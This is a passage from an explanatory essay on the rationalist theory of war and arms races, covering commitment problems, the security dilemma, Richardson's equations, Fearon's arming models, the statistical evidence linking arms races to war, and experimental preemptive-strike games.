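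Powell turned to commitment problems because private information explains some wars badly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, and by then the two sides must have known a good deal about each other's strength. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. It went to war after it became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have led to a settlement.

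Powell also pointed out that the original puzzle ignores the cost of keeping the peace. States that deter each other have to pay for weapons year after year. If they are very patient, at least one of them will prefer war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on deterrence. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, similarly found that when war would do little enough damage, even evenly matched countries attack each other to avoid future spending on arms. Both sides would still be better off disarming than fighting, but only if they could rely on each other to stay disarmed.

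### Objections

Theories that explain war by hidden information are hard to test, because what was hidden from leaders may also be hidden from historians. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that explaining a particular war this way is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Critics add that states always have secrets and can never fully bind themselves to their promises, so these facts cannot explain why war breaks out in one year and not another.

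Fearon accepted that the two conditions are always present but replied that their severity varies. Wars should be more likely when power is about to shift sharply or when the expected losses from fighting are small. Researchers can therefore compare many cases, though this does not answer Gartzke's point about single ones. Outsiders can also check for commitment problems more easily than for secrets, because they can often see that a state is growing stronger.

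Another objection is that leaders are overconfident. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and he attributed such disagreements to moods that have no basis in fact. Russia in 1904 may be an example, since many Russians looked down on the Japanese army. Fearon conceded that limited reasoning may be a more important source of disagreements about strength than private information is. If private information about strength were often important, a leader whose opponent refused to back down should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. The objection has less force against preventive war, which can happen even when both sides agree exactly on the odds.

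Leaders may also gain from wars that leave their countries worse off. Fearon thought this very important in practice but left it out of his analysis, which treated each state as a single actor. Powell showed how to include it. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize and that A would win with probability 0.6. A as a whole should accept any share above 0.48, and B will concede up to 0.68. But whichever faction rules A takes four fifths of what A has, and its rival at home gets the rest. The current ruling faction has a 40 per cent chance of staying in power in peace and a 90 per cent chance if A wins a war. It will therefore hold out for about 0.81, more than the 0.68 that B will concede.

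The faction's rivals at home would gain from paying it to keep the peace, but they cannot commit to continue paying once they are in power. The bargaining theory still applies, but the commitment problem is now between groups within the country. The theory no longer supports the claim that nobody wanted the war, because the faction that chose it expected to benefit.

### The Iraq War

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a hard test for rational explanations of war, because Iraq turned out not to have the weapons the United States said it was trying to remove. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that the invasion was still a rational preventive war. American leaders thought that a nuclear weapon would make Saddam Hussein immune to attack, and they expected to lose little in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. Saddam could not prove that he was not secretly building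 a nuclear weapon. UN inspections gave ambiguous results, and he seems to have wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to remain unsure.

Debs and Monteiro changed the theory to fit such cases. In Fearon's model a state becomes stronger, whereas in theirs it chooses whether to invest in new weapons. If its rival could detect every such investment, the threat of attack would deter it and there would be no war. War becomes possible when an investment might go unnoticed. Their account also explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea's conventional weapons could do terrible damage to the United States and its allies, so a war would have been much more destructive. Getting nuclear weapons would also have changed North Korea's position less, because the United States already had few good options against it.

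In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) disagreed with earlier rationalist accounts and argued that both governments had deluded themselves. He did not think secrets were an important obstacle, and he argued that the theory overlooked domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after the war. Washington Monthly raised a related objection to Debs and Monteiro, arguing that the United States had planned from the outset to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy, which goes well beyond destroying a weapons programme.

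The theory explains the American fear of a sudden shift in power, and Iraq's inability to offer reassurance, better than it explains the estimates behind the decision to invade. Debs and Monteiro admit that they cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much, and they call the evidence that Iraq might give one to terrorists flimsy. They compare the decision to the "one percent doctrine", under which the United States should treat an unlikely but disastrous event as if it were certain. A rational decision maker would weigh the harm by its probability before comparing it with the full cost of war, including the occupation. Leaders who shared the administration's fears but made that calculation might not have invaded.

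## How arms races arise and whether they lead to war

In the bargaining models, a sudden shift in power can start a war whatever its cause. States often create such shifts by buying weapons, and their rivals respond by buying more. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, defines arms races as enduring rivalries between two hostile powers that prompt them to compete for military strength. Each side buys more weapons because the other has done so or because it expects the other to. Most military spending doesn't fit this description. A government may replace old ships or raise soldiers' pay even if no rival changes its forces.

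The two sides in an arms race need not buy the same things. Castle builders once competed with the makers of siege equipment, and modern rivals may compete over the accuracy of their missiles instead of the number. According to *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), states often adjust their forces when a rival's policy changes, but statistical studies typically find only 20 to 30 full-scale races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War.

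### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race, because the steps one takes for its own safety often make the other less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem around that time.

Jervis argued that states, unlike householders who bar their windows, often cannot protect themselves without threatening others. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid another country's coast and cut off its colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because Germany did build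 its navy against Britain, but the Germans knew that Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

The dilemma is worse for states that could not survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of smaller states. American officials later disagreed about the hydrogen bomb for a similar reason. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union lead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

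Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. In an arms race, the important quantity is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Suppose 60 cents is enough, and a state spends an extra $100 million on attack. Its rival can restore its safety for $60 million. Even if the first state sees this as a new threat and responds at the same rate, it spends only another $36 million, and if the responses continue this way, total spending approaches $250 million. If it took $1.20 to offset each dollar, the responses would grow without limit, from $120 million to $144 million to $173 million and so on.

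It also matters whether rivals can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When Jervis was writing in the 1970s, land-based missiles could destroy other land-based missiles, so each side's additions threatened the other whatever their purpose. Submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were of little use against other submarines. If both sides had relied on submarine missiles, either could have built as many as it liked without giving the other a reason to respond. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would have needed forces for hunting submarines. Building such forces would not have been a sure sign of that aim, since a state might also want them to protect its shipping.

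Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Closest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A security dilemma, but rivals may all be able to feel safe. Closest case: most of history |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Hypothetical case: both sides rely on missile submarines that are easy to hunt | Doubly stable. Europe in the 1900s, if its leaders had understood their weapons |

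The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. A state that is content with what it has must then buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and attacking may be its best protection. If the weapons look the same but defence has the advantage, states still alarm one another, but they can safely respond slowly. If attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, peaceful states can recognise one another and get some warning of an aggressor, although they may still be tempted to strike first. The situation is safest when defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, because a peaceful state has no reason to buy offensive weapons and a state that buys them reveals its aggressive intentions.

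Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders expected attack to win quickly when defence in fact had the advantage. Jervis admitted that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers, with the same beliefs, had avoided war in several earlier crises. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) summarises earlier research as finding that an advantage for attack makes states that want territory more likely to attack, as well as frightened ones. So even if wars are more common when attack has the advantage, fear may not be the reason.

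### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described arms races mathematically. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, A and B, his equations for how fast they change are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly the growing burden of its own arms restrains each country, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which make a country arm even if its rival has no weapons.

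Suppose restraint is 1 and grievance is 10 on both sides, and both start with no weapons. If each side's reaction is 0.5, their arms level off at 20 each, the point where 0.5*x* − *x* + 10 = 0, with *x* being each side's arms. If the reaction is 1.2, each new weapon provokes more building than its cost discourages, and the growth never stops.

| Time | Each side's arms if reaction is 0.5 | Each side's arms if reaction is 1.2 |
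|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 11 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 86 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 319 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 2,680 |

The general condition follows from looking at one round of reactions. A stops building when *ax* = *ky* + *g*, so if B adds one unit, A wants *k*/*a* more. B then wants *l*/*b* times that amount. A full round therefore multiplies the original increase by *kl*/*ab*, and the increases die away only if

*kl* < *ab*.

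If they do, A settles at (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*), and B's level follows in the same way.

One cautious country can be enough to stop a race. If A's reaction is 1.2 but B's is only 0.5, the product is 0.6, and A settles at 55 and B at 37.5. Adding a third country can make a stable rivalry unstable. If each of three countries has a reaction of 0.6 to each of the others, any two of them alone would settle. With all three, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, so their arms grow without limit. Disarmament may not last. In the settling case, two countries that scrapped all their weapons but kept their grievances would build back up to 20.

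Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its accelerating growth as support for them. Later researchers have estimated similar equations for many rivals and, according to Smith, have found only limited evidence that rivals react to each other's spending in a stable way. The evidence looked stronger for India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Smith also points out that the model does not specify what counts as arms or how quickly countries react. Researchers can therefore keep changing these assumptions until the results match what they already believed.

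The equations do not include a decision to go to war. A critic told Richardson that it would be more natural to interpret endless growth in arms as bankruptcy. They do not include any other decisions either. Richardson wrote that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A race of this kind is not structural danger as defined earlier, because leaders who did stop to think might end it. (Economists have since derived similar equations from states that plan rationally for nuclear war, so the pattern itself does not prove that anyone is being thoughtless.)

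### When arming is a choice

Fearon replaced the automatic reactions with choices. In each round of his model, two equal states decide whether to build one more weapon. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Weapons last forever, and in the simplest version an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many as the defender.

Suppose that *m* is 1.5. If both states have two weapons, one that builds a third while the other does not can attack and win. At three each, a state that gets one ahead has only a third more, which isn't enough. Both therefore build three weapons and stop. If attack is easier, they have to build more before either is safe:

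| Advantage an attacker needs | Weapons each side builds |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.2 to 1 | 6 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

Both states would be better off if they could commit to staying unarmed. But they can't enforce that commitment by threatening to punish violations later, because a conquered state can't retaliate. In this model, a state that falls behind its rival in weapons risks being attacked, so building weapons keeps the peace.

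As in Powell's account of deterrence, the cost of arms can cause a war. In a more realistic version of Fearon's model, a state's chance of winning depends on the balance of weapons. In his illustrations, each state has an income of 1 per period, a weapon costs 0.5, victory adds 0.8 to the winner's income, and each state values the next period at 0.9 of the present one. If the chance of winning equals a state's share of all the weapons, both states are safe once they have three each. By his formulas, this peace is worth an average of about 0.865 per period to each state, slightly more than the 0.86 it could expect from building one weapon and fighting at even odds. If a lead in weapons counts for more, so that the odds of winning are the square of the ratio of weapons, the states are not safe until they have six each. Peace is then worth only about 0.77, less than the 0.86 from fighting, so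 they fight at the start. Permanent peace without weapons would have been worth 1 to each.

Even so, the states' aims are part of the cause. They race only if each values the other's territory at more than the cost of the weapon needed to take it. Fearon's symmetric race therefore resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma more than a Stag Hunt, since both states are tempted to conquer as well as afraid of being conquered.

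When a greedy state wants territory and its satisfied rival doesn't, each has reason to keep the other uncertain about whether it will arm. If the satisfied state were certain to arm, the greedy one would have no reason to pay for an army it couldn't use. But if the greedy state never armed, the satisfied one would stop arming, and the greedy one could then build and attack. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, 98.6 per cent of such contests end in peace as soon as the satisfied state arms alone, and only about 0.2 per cent end in war. Longer races are more dangerous. If both states build at the outset, the chance of war from then on rises to about 2.5 per cent. In another example, in which the greedy state wants territory slightly less and both states care less about the future, that chance is 46 per cent.

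Jackson and Morelli found that lasting peace is generally impossible when the costs of war are neither very high nor very low. In their model, two states pay for their forces again in every period and choose their spending simultaneously. If both always spent the same amount and stayed at peace, either could spend slightly less without becoming worth attacking, so the arrangement would not last. States instead vary unpredictably between three levels of spending. Doves spend little and are sometimes attacked, hawks spend enough to attack doves, and states in the middle spend enough to deter hawks but do not plan to attack. Peace may last a long time, but eventually one state will be a hawk while the other is a dove, and the hawk will attack.

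In Jackson and Morelli's model, war becomes less frequent when technology makes extra arms more decisive, because more states choose forces that offset each other. In Fearon's model, a similar change can make equal states fight at the start. The results seem to differ because the models make different assumptions about whether forces last and what each side can see before it chooses. Jackson and Morelli point out that states reach a permanent stalemate in a similar model by Powell, in which they take turns. Advice about whether stronger weapons will keep the peace therefore depends on details that are hard to establish for real rivals.

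These models also help distinguish a reasonable response to a threat from a needless race. A state is right to arm if its rival would otherwise attack, although both would do better under a binding agreement. But when both states would gladly stay unarmed if they could trust each other, neither gains anything from the race. Baliga and Sjöström's spiral is one way well-informed leaders can end up in such a race.

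Leaders often have to act before they know which situation they are in. Between the wars, many in Britain and France thought better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, and they expected defence to have the advantage in the next war. According to Jervis, these beliefs made them reluctant to respond quickly to German rearmament. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* attributes the Second World War to the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

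### Pressure from inside each country

Some researchers doubt that rivals are reacting to each other at all. Smith quotes the German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought histories of individual weapons made the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious". Senghaas attributed build-ups to each country's own armaments policy. Other explanations include the influence of interest groups, the demands of leading an alliance, authoritarian rule and the momentum of technology.

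Spending figures alone are not enough to identify an arms race. If two defence ministries each persuade their governments to raise spending by 5 per cent a year, the result looks like a race even if neither ministry considers the other country. Two countries may also be responding to a third. A better test is whether one side's plans change when the other's do.

In 1981, Thomas Wolfe, John Steinbruner and Ernest May completed a long history of the American and Soviet build-ups from 1945 to 1972 for the US Defense Department. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* calls it the most thorough study of the subject and reports that it largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for either side's decisions about its forces. This finding is important evidence against the best-known example of an arms race, but other historians can't easily check it because it rests on documents that the essay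 describes as still classified.

Events after 1972 suggest that internal pressure and rivalry can work together. That year's arms control treaties limited the number of certain weapons, and both superpowers then spent heavily on improving theirs. According to the same essay, Soviet military chiefs who disliked the treaties pressed Leonid Brezhnev to deploy the SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe. The SS-20 alarmed NATO governments and led to a new crisis over missiles in Europe. In Richardson's terms, domestic pressure can act like a grievance, making a country arm regardless of what its rival has. The rival may then react to the new weapons without knowing the reason for them.

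### Whether arms races lead to war

After the First World War, Lord Grey (formerly Sir Edward Grey) wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Richardson found only weak historical support for this view. Historians had mentioned an arms race in connection with just 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, although he suspected that they had missed some arms races.

Michael Wallace published the first influential statistical test of whether arms races lead to war in 1979. For each of 99 serious disputes between major powers, he calculated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand. He then multiplied the two rates, intending the result to be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Disputes that followed an arms race nearly always ended in war, and other disputes hardly ever did.

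Critics found serious problems with this result. A very rapid build-up by one side could produce a high score even if the other side was doing little. Much of the evidence also came from the two world wars, which Wallace had divided into many separate pairs of countries, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way. Paul Diehl tried to repeat the study in 1983 with revised measures and found no clear relationship. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then compared the competing measures and lists of disputes. It found a positive and statistically significant link with all of them, and leaving out the contested cases from the world wars made little difference.

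| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, disputes were about three times as likely to become wars if they followed an arms race. But about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars began without one. Grey was wrong that arms races inevitably lead to war, although they may still be a useful warning sign.

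The figures may also make arms races look more dangerous than they are. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, pointed out that earlier studies could not separate the races that made conflict worse from those that deterred it. A study that looks only at disputes will miss any race that prevented one. In an invented example, 100 pairs of rivals would have 40 disputes and four wars if they did not arm. If they did arm, only the ten most bitter pairs would have a dispute, and three of those disputes would become wars. Arming would prevent one war, but the share of disputes that became wars would rise from 10 per cent to 30 per cent.

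Hostility may also cause both the weapons and the war. Governments arm against countries they expect to fight, and researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of bad relations. Britain and France had the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, a naval competition that *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* says never led to anything close to war. The wars they did fight were against powers they were not racing. One peaceful race cannot show that races are harmless on average, but it fits the view that the political dispute matters more than the weapons.

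Fearon's model suggests why the average link between arms races and war might be weak. When equal rivals keep pace, the build-up does not make war more likely. The risk rises when one side gets far enough ahead to prefer fighting to the status quo, or when both expect that keeping pace will cost more than a war. Studies that record only whether both sides were arming cannot distinguish these cases from a race that ends in a stable balance.

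## Whether the fault lies in the structure or in the people

Historians can rarely tell whether different leaders would have avoided an arms race or a war, because no two sets of leaders have faced exactly the same situation. The structural explanation therefore depends on an argument as well as on evidence. In its most general form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each party chooses what best serves its own aims, given what it believes the others will do.
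2. Every party ranks the result below another outcome that they could have reached together.
3. No party can get a better result by changing its own choice alone.
4. The danger therefore lies in how the choices depend on one another, and better reasoning by the people making them would not remove it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is defined to meet all three conditions. Real rivalries may not meet them, and some philosophers have denied that a rational player would defect even in the game itself.

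### Mistakes about the rival

A leader can choose rationally on the basis of false beliefs. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis argued that leaders' perceptions often differ from reality and from their rivals' perceptions, both randomly and systematically. Leaders who don't understand how the other side sees the world are therefore likely to make threats that misfire.

In *Between Peace and War* (1981), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied more than two dozen crises and found that leaders who badly needed a success tended to convince themselves that their rival would back down. He and Janice Gross Stein developed the point with Jervis in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). Before the 1982 Falklands War, Argentina's military government did not expect Britain to fight for the islands, and Britain did not expect an invasion. Stein's main case was the 1973 war, in which Egypt's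 president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel although he knew it was stronger, because he found the existing situation intolerable. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would wait until it could match Israel in the air.

Jervis thought that spirals of fear persist partly because the leaders involved do not understand them. But Baliga and Sjöström showed that private doubt about a rival can be enough to produce a spiral, and Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes one type, caused by the security dilemma, that states enter knowingly. A spiral therefore does not require bad reasoning, though the leaders in actual spirals may still have reasoned badly.

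Many of the beliefs that critics call misperceptions are not errors of reasoning. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is an imperfect view of what the rival has done, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a serious escalation. A leader who reasons perfectly could still face all three problems, but would not make the mistake of expecting a rival to back down just because he needed it to.

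Finding that leaders made an error before a war is not enough to blame the war on it, because correcting the error might not have kept the peace. Argentina's leaders might well not have invaded the Falklands if they had known that Britain would fight. British and French leaders, however, would probably have gone to war sooner if they had understood Hitler's aims earlier in the 1930s.

### Rivals who prefer the danger

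Hitler is also the obvious counterexample to the premise that everyone would prefer another outcome. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 1940 speech in which Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said that Germany's enemies had "let us slip through the risky zone" until Germany was better armed than they were. Hitler wanted more than any settlement Britain would have accepted, so the danger came mainly from his aims.

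A government can also prefer an arms race without wanting a war. Jervis noted that cooperation is especially difficult when pressure from the military and the arms industry leads a government to value weapons for their own sake. Such a government might rank an arms race above mutual restraint, even if most of its citizens would not.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model of mistrust that tragic spirals between states that only want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Schelling's threshold for attacking out of fear suggests that the share depends on how much a state would gain from a surprise attack. If the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of facing an aggressor, and both sides' estimates are accurate, fewer than a quarter of the resulting conflicts are between two peaceful states (0.5 times 0.5). If the gain from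 surprise lowers the threshold to 10 per cent, the share can be as high as about 81 per cent (0.9 times 0.9).

Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute Kydd's conclusion for rivals who face each other repeatedly. They find that tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misperception approaches zero. Suppose two peaceful states each have a 1 per cent chance per year of mistaking a harmless act for a hostile one. The chance of at least one mistake in 50 years is 63 per cent. The state that makes the mistake retaliates. Its rival, which did nothing hostile and does not know about the mistake, takes the retaliation as evidence of aggression, and the two may stay hostile indefinitely. If both sides knew about the mistake, they could eventually return to cooperation.

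Even an aggressive state may prefer some bargain to fighting, since war is costly. The structural argument requires only that both sides could have had that better outcome if both had chosen it. A critic can reply that the bargain was never really available if one side would have broken it, but the two sides' inability to rely on each other is part of the structural problem.

### Whether leaders choose their game

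The premise that no party can do better alone covers only the options in the payoff table, and governments partly determine those options. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each put nuclear missiles in submarines without needing the other's agreement, and each side's move made both safer. Before then, neither side was trapped in the strict sense, because each could improve its position alone. Leaders who had failed to take such a step would have been partly responsible for the danger that remained.

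Leaders can also put themselves in a worse situation. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new area that Britain had to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways of India, and that these gateways kept getting further from India. Each extension may have been a sensible way to protect the last one, but Britain had chosen to hold the territory that made it vulnerable. Jervis also points out that leaders in the same objective position can differ in how much they will sacrifice for a little more security. Those who would sacrifice almost anything react to smaller threats and demand more weapons, which puts their rivals in a harder situation.

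However, choosing which game to play may itself be a strategic game, as Schelling showed with his model of warning systems. Leaders also inherit commitments, and they cannot bind their successors. A state that fully trusts its rival's present government may still arm because it fears the next one. Testing the structural argument therefore requires asking in each case whether a government could have reduced the danger alone without leaving itself worse off.

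### Whether structure is an excuse

Leaders who say they had no choice usually mean that restraint would have left them worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is individually rational, but nobody forces a player to do it, and it harms the other player, who drops either from his second-best outcome to his worst or from his best to his third-best. Whether the loss a player avoids by defecting excuses that harm depends on the size of each. A state that would have lost some prestige has a weaker excuse than one that would have been conquered.

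In a Stag Hunt, a leader's only excuse for defecting is that he expected others to defect too. That may be a good excuse if he had strong evidence, but it is weaker if his own speeches and weapons helped convince the others that he would defect.

The people who set up a game may bear more responsibility than those who play it. The prosecutor in the Prisoner's Dilemma chose the prison terms so that both prisoners would confess. Most dangerous rivalries have no such designer, and thousands of officials, voters and companies keep them going by doing what is normally expected of them. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who contribute to an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame for how it arose, and that those with more power over the structure have a greater responsibility. Martha Nussbaum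 objected in her foreword that Young was too quick to set blame aside, because people who have such a responsibility and do nothing eventually become guilty.

A structural explanation is compatible with blaming the leaders, because it describes what would happen if they reasoned better and leaves open what they owed to others.

### Whether it is rational to defect

A more radical objection is that a theory of rationality must be wrong if everyone who follows it does badly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if each person achieves the aims it gives them less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is true of the theory that each person should do what is best for himself.

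Parfit did not think this refuted the theory, because the theory is about what would be best for each individual, and each prisoner does gain by following it. He thought the result was more damaging to ordinary morality, which is supposed to be a code for everyone. In one of his examples, two parents who cannot communicate can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Leaders who feel a special duty to their own citizens can end up in the same position, so making leaders more conscientious may not be enough.

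Gauthier, who also defended deterrent threats, argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", someone who cooperates with people who seem likely to do the same and defects against everyone else. Such a person benefits because other cooperators will recognise him and work with him.

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and the other half always defect, and use the rankings in the Prisoner's Dilemma table as scores. Constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p*, and defectors trick them with probability *q*. When people meet at random, a constrained maximiser averages 2 + 0.5*p* − 0.5*q* and a defector averages 2 + *q*. The constrained maximiser does better only if *p* is more than three times *q*. With *p* at 90 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, the constrained maximiser averages 2.35 and the defector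 2.2. If *q* rises to 40 per cent, the constrained maximiser averages 2.25 and the defector 2.4.

Critics usually reply that Gauthier showed only that people benefit from being disposed to cooperate, or from appearing to be, and that defecting still brings a higher score when the time comes to act. The economist Ken Binmore added that if players can read each other's dispositions before they choose, they are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The need to read dispositions is a serious problem for applying Gauthier's idea to states, which hide their weapons and plans and can change governments.

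In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote a column for *Scientific American*, proposed a different reason to cooperate. If two players are equally rational and face the same choice, he argued, they should expect to reach the same answer. That leaves only joint cooperation and joint defection, and both players do better if they cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality.

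Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with 20 acquaintances. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen people defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each.

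The standard objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting scores higher whatever the other has decided. Some decision theorists reply that a player's choice can still matter as evidence of what the other will choose. With the scores in the earlier table, a player who treats his choice this way should cooperate if he thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to choose as he does. Philosophers still disagree about whether such evidence is a good reason to act. Even if it is, it helps only players who reason very much alike, unlike Hofstadter's acquaintances.

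### The same kind of people in different situations

Experimenters, unlike historians, can put people drawn from the same pool into different games. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether people attack out of fear or spite. Two anonymous players each received 1,500 yen and a button they could press within 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half of the players attacked. When only one player had a button, and so had no attack to fear, just one person in 26 pressed it.

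Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes the players as attacking with no reasonable expectation that the other would want to, but the payoffs suggest that attacking may have been more reasonable than this implies. If a player thinks the other will attack with probability *p*, and each is equally likely to be faster when both attack, holding back is worth 1,500 − 1,000*p* yen on average and attacking is worth 1,400 − 450*p*. Attacking is better whenever *p* is above 18 per cent. A player who correctly guessed that about half of the others would attack could expect roughly 1,175 yen from attacking and 1,000 from holding back. The game is a Stag Hunt, and players had good reason to fear the other side because so many people were afraid.

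*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a second experiment, in which 176 Japanese students started with 1,000 yen and the victim of an attack lost only 500. By the same calculation, attacking now paid only if the chance of being attacked exceeded 33 per cent. The attack rate was 19 per cent, so those who attacked did give up money on average. This fits the theory, although the two experiments differed in other ways, such as how much time the players had.

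In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a longer game in which players earned money over many rounds and could disable each other at any point. A disabled player lost all earnings so far and most future income, and could not strike back. They found no pure nastiness among players but a strong fear of it in others, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. As many as 80 per cent of players struck, according to a later study of arms races by Abbink and two other economists.

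That study, by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, divided 228 Australian students into pairs for 13 rounds. The students earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 a round from lotteries, and in each of the first 12 rounds they could spend AU$1 on a "rocket". For AU$1.50, a player could strike. The strike disabled the other player if the attacker had more rockets, both players if they had the same number, and only the attacker if he had fewer. A disabled player lost all past earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. The experimenters compared four versions:

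| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| One player starts ahead, and the two can also bargain over AU$7 each round | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and in 13 of these somebody struck, usually as soon as he had the lead. When rockets were hidden, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, but nobody in those pairs struck. An attacker could not be sure he had more rockets, and he could lose everything if he guessed wrong. Hiding the rockets prevented strikes but did not reduce spending on rockets. When Abbink and colleagues asked players in the first two versions why they had bought rockets, 82 per cent said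 it was for security and fewer than 5 per cent said it was to attack.

These results show that changing the rules can greatly change how often ordinary people attack. But they are not an example of structural danger in the strict sense, because perfectly rational players who knew each other to be perfectly rational would not have bought any rockets. Striking in the last round costs money and gains nothing, so none of them would do it. They would then have no need for rockets in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The experimenters accept that their results contradict this prediction, and point out that even a small doubt about whether everyone is rational can make rational players behave differently.

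The players were students risking about AU$30 each, and there were at most 30 pairs in each version. Individuals also affected the outcome within each version. Four of the 17 unequal pairs in the first version stayed at peace, and three players attacked in the last round, when attacking could no longer protect them. In the Japanese button experiment, 30 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women attacked.

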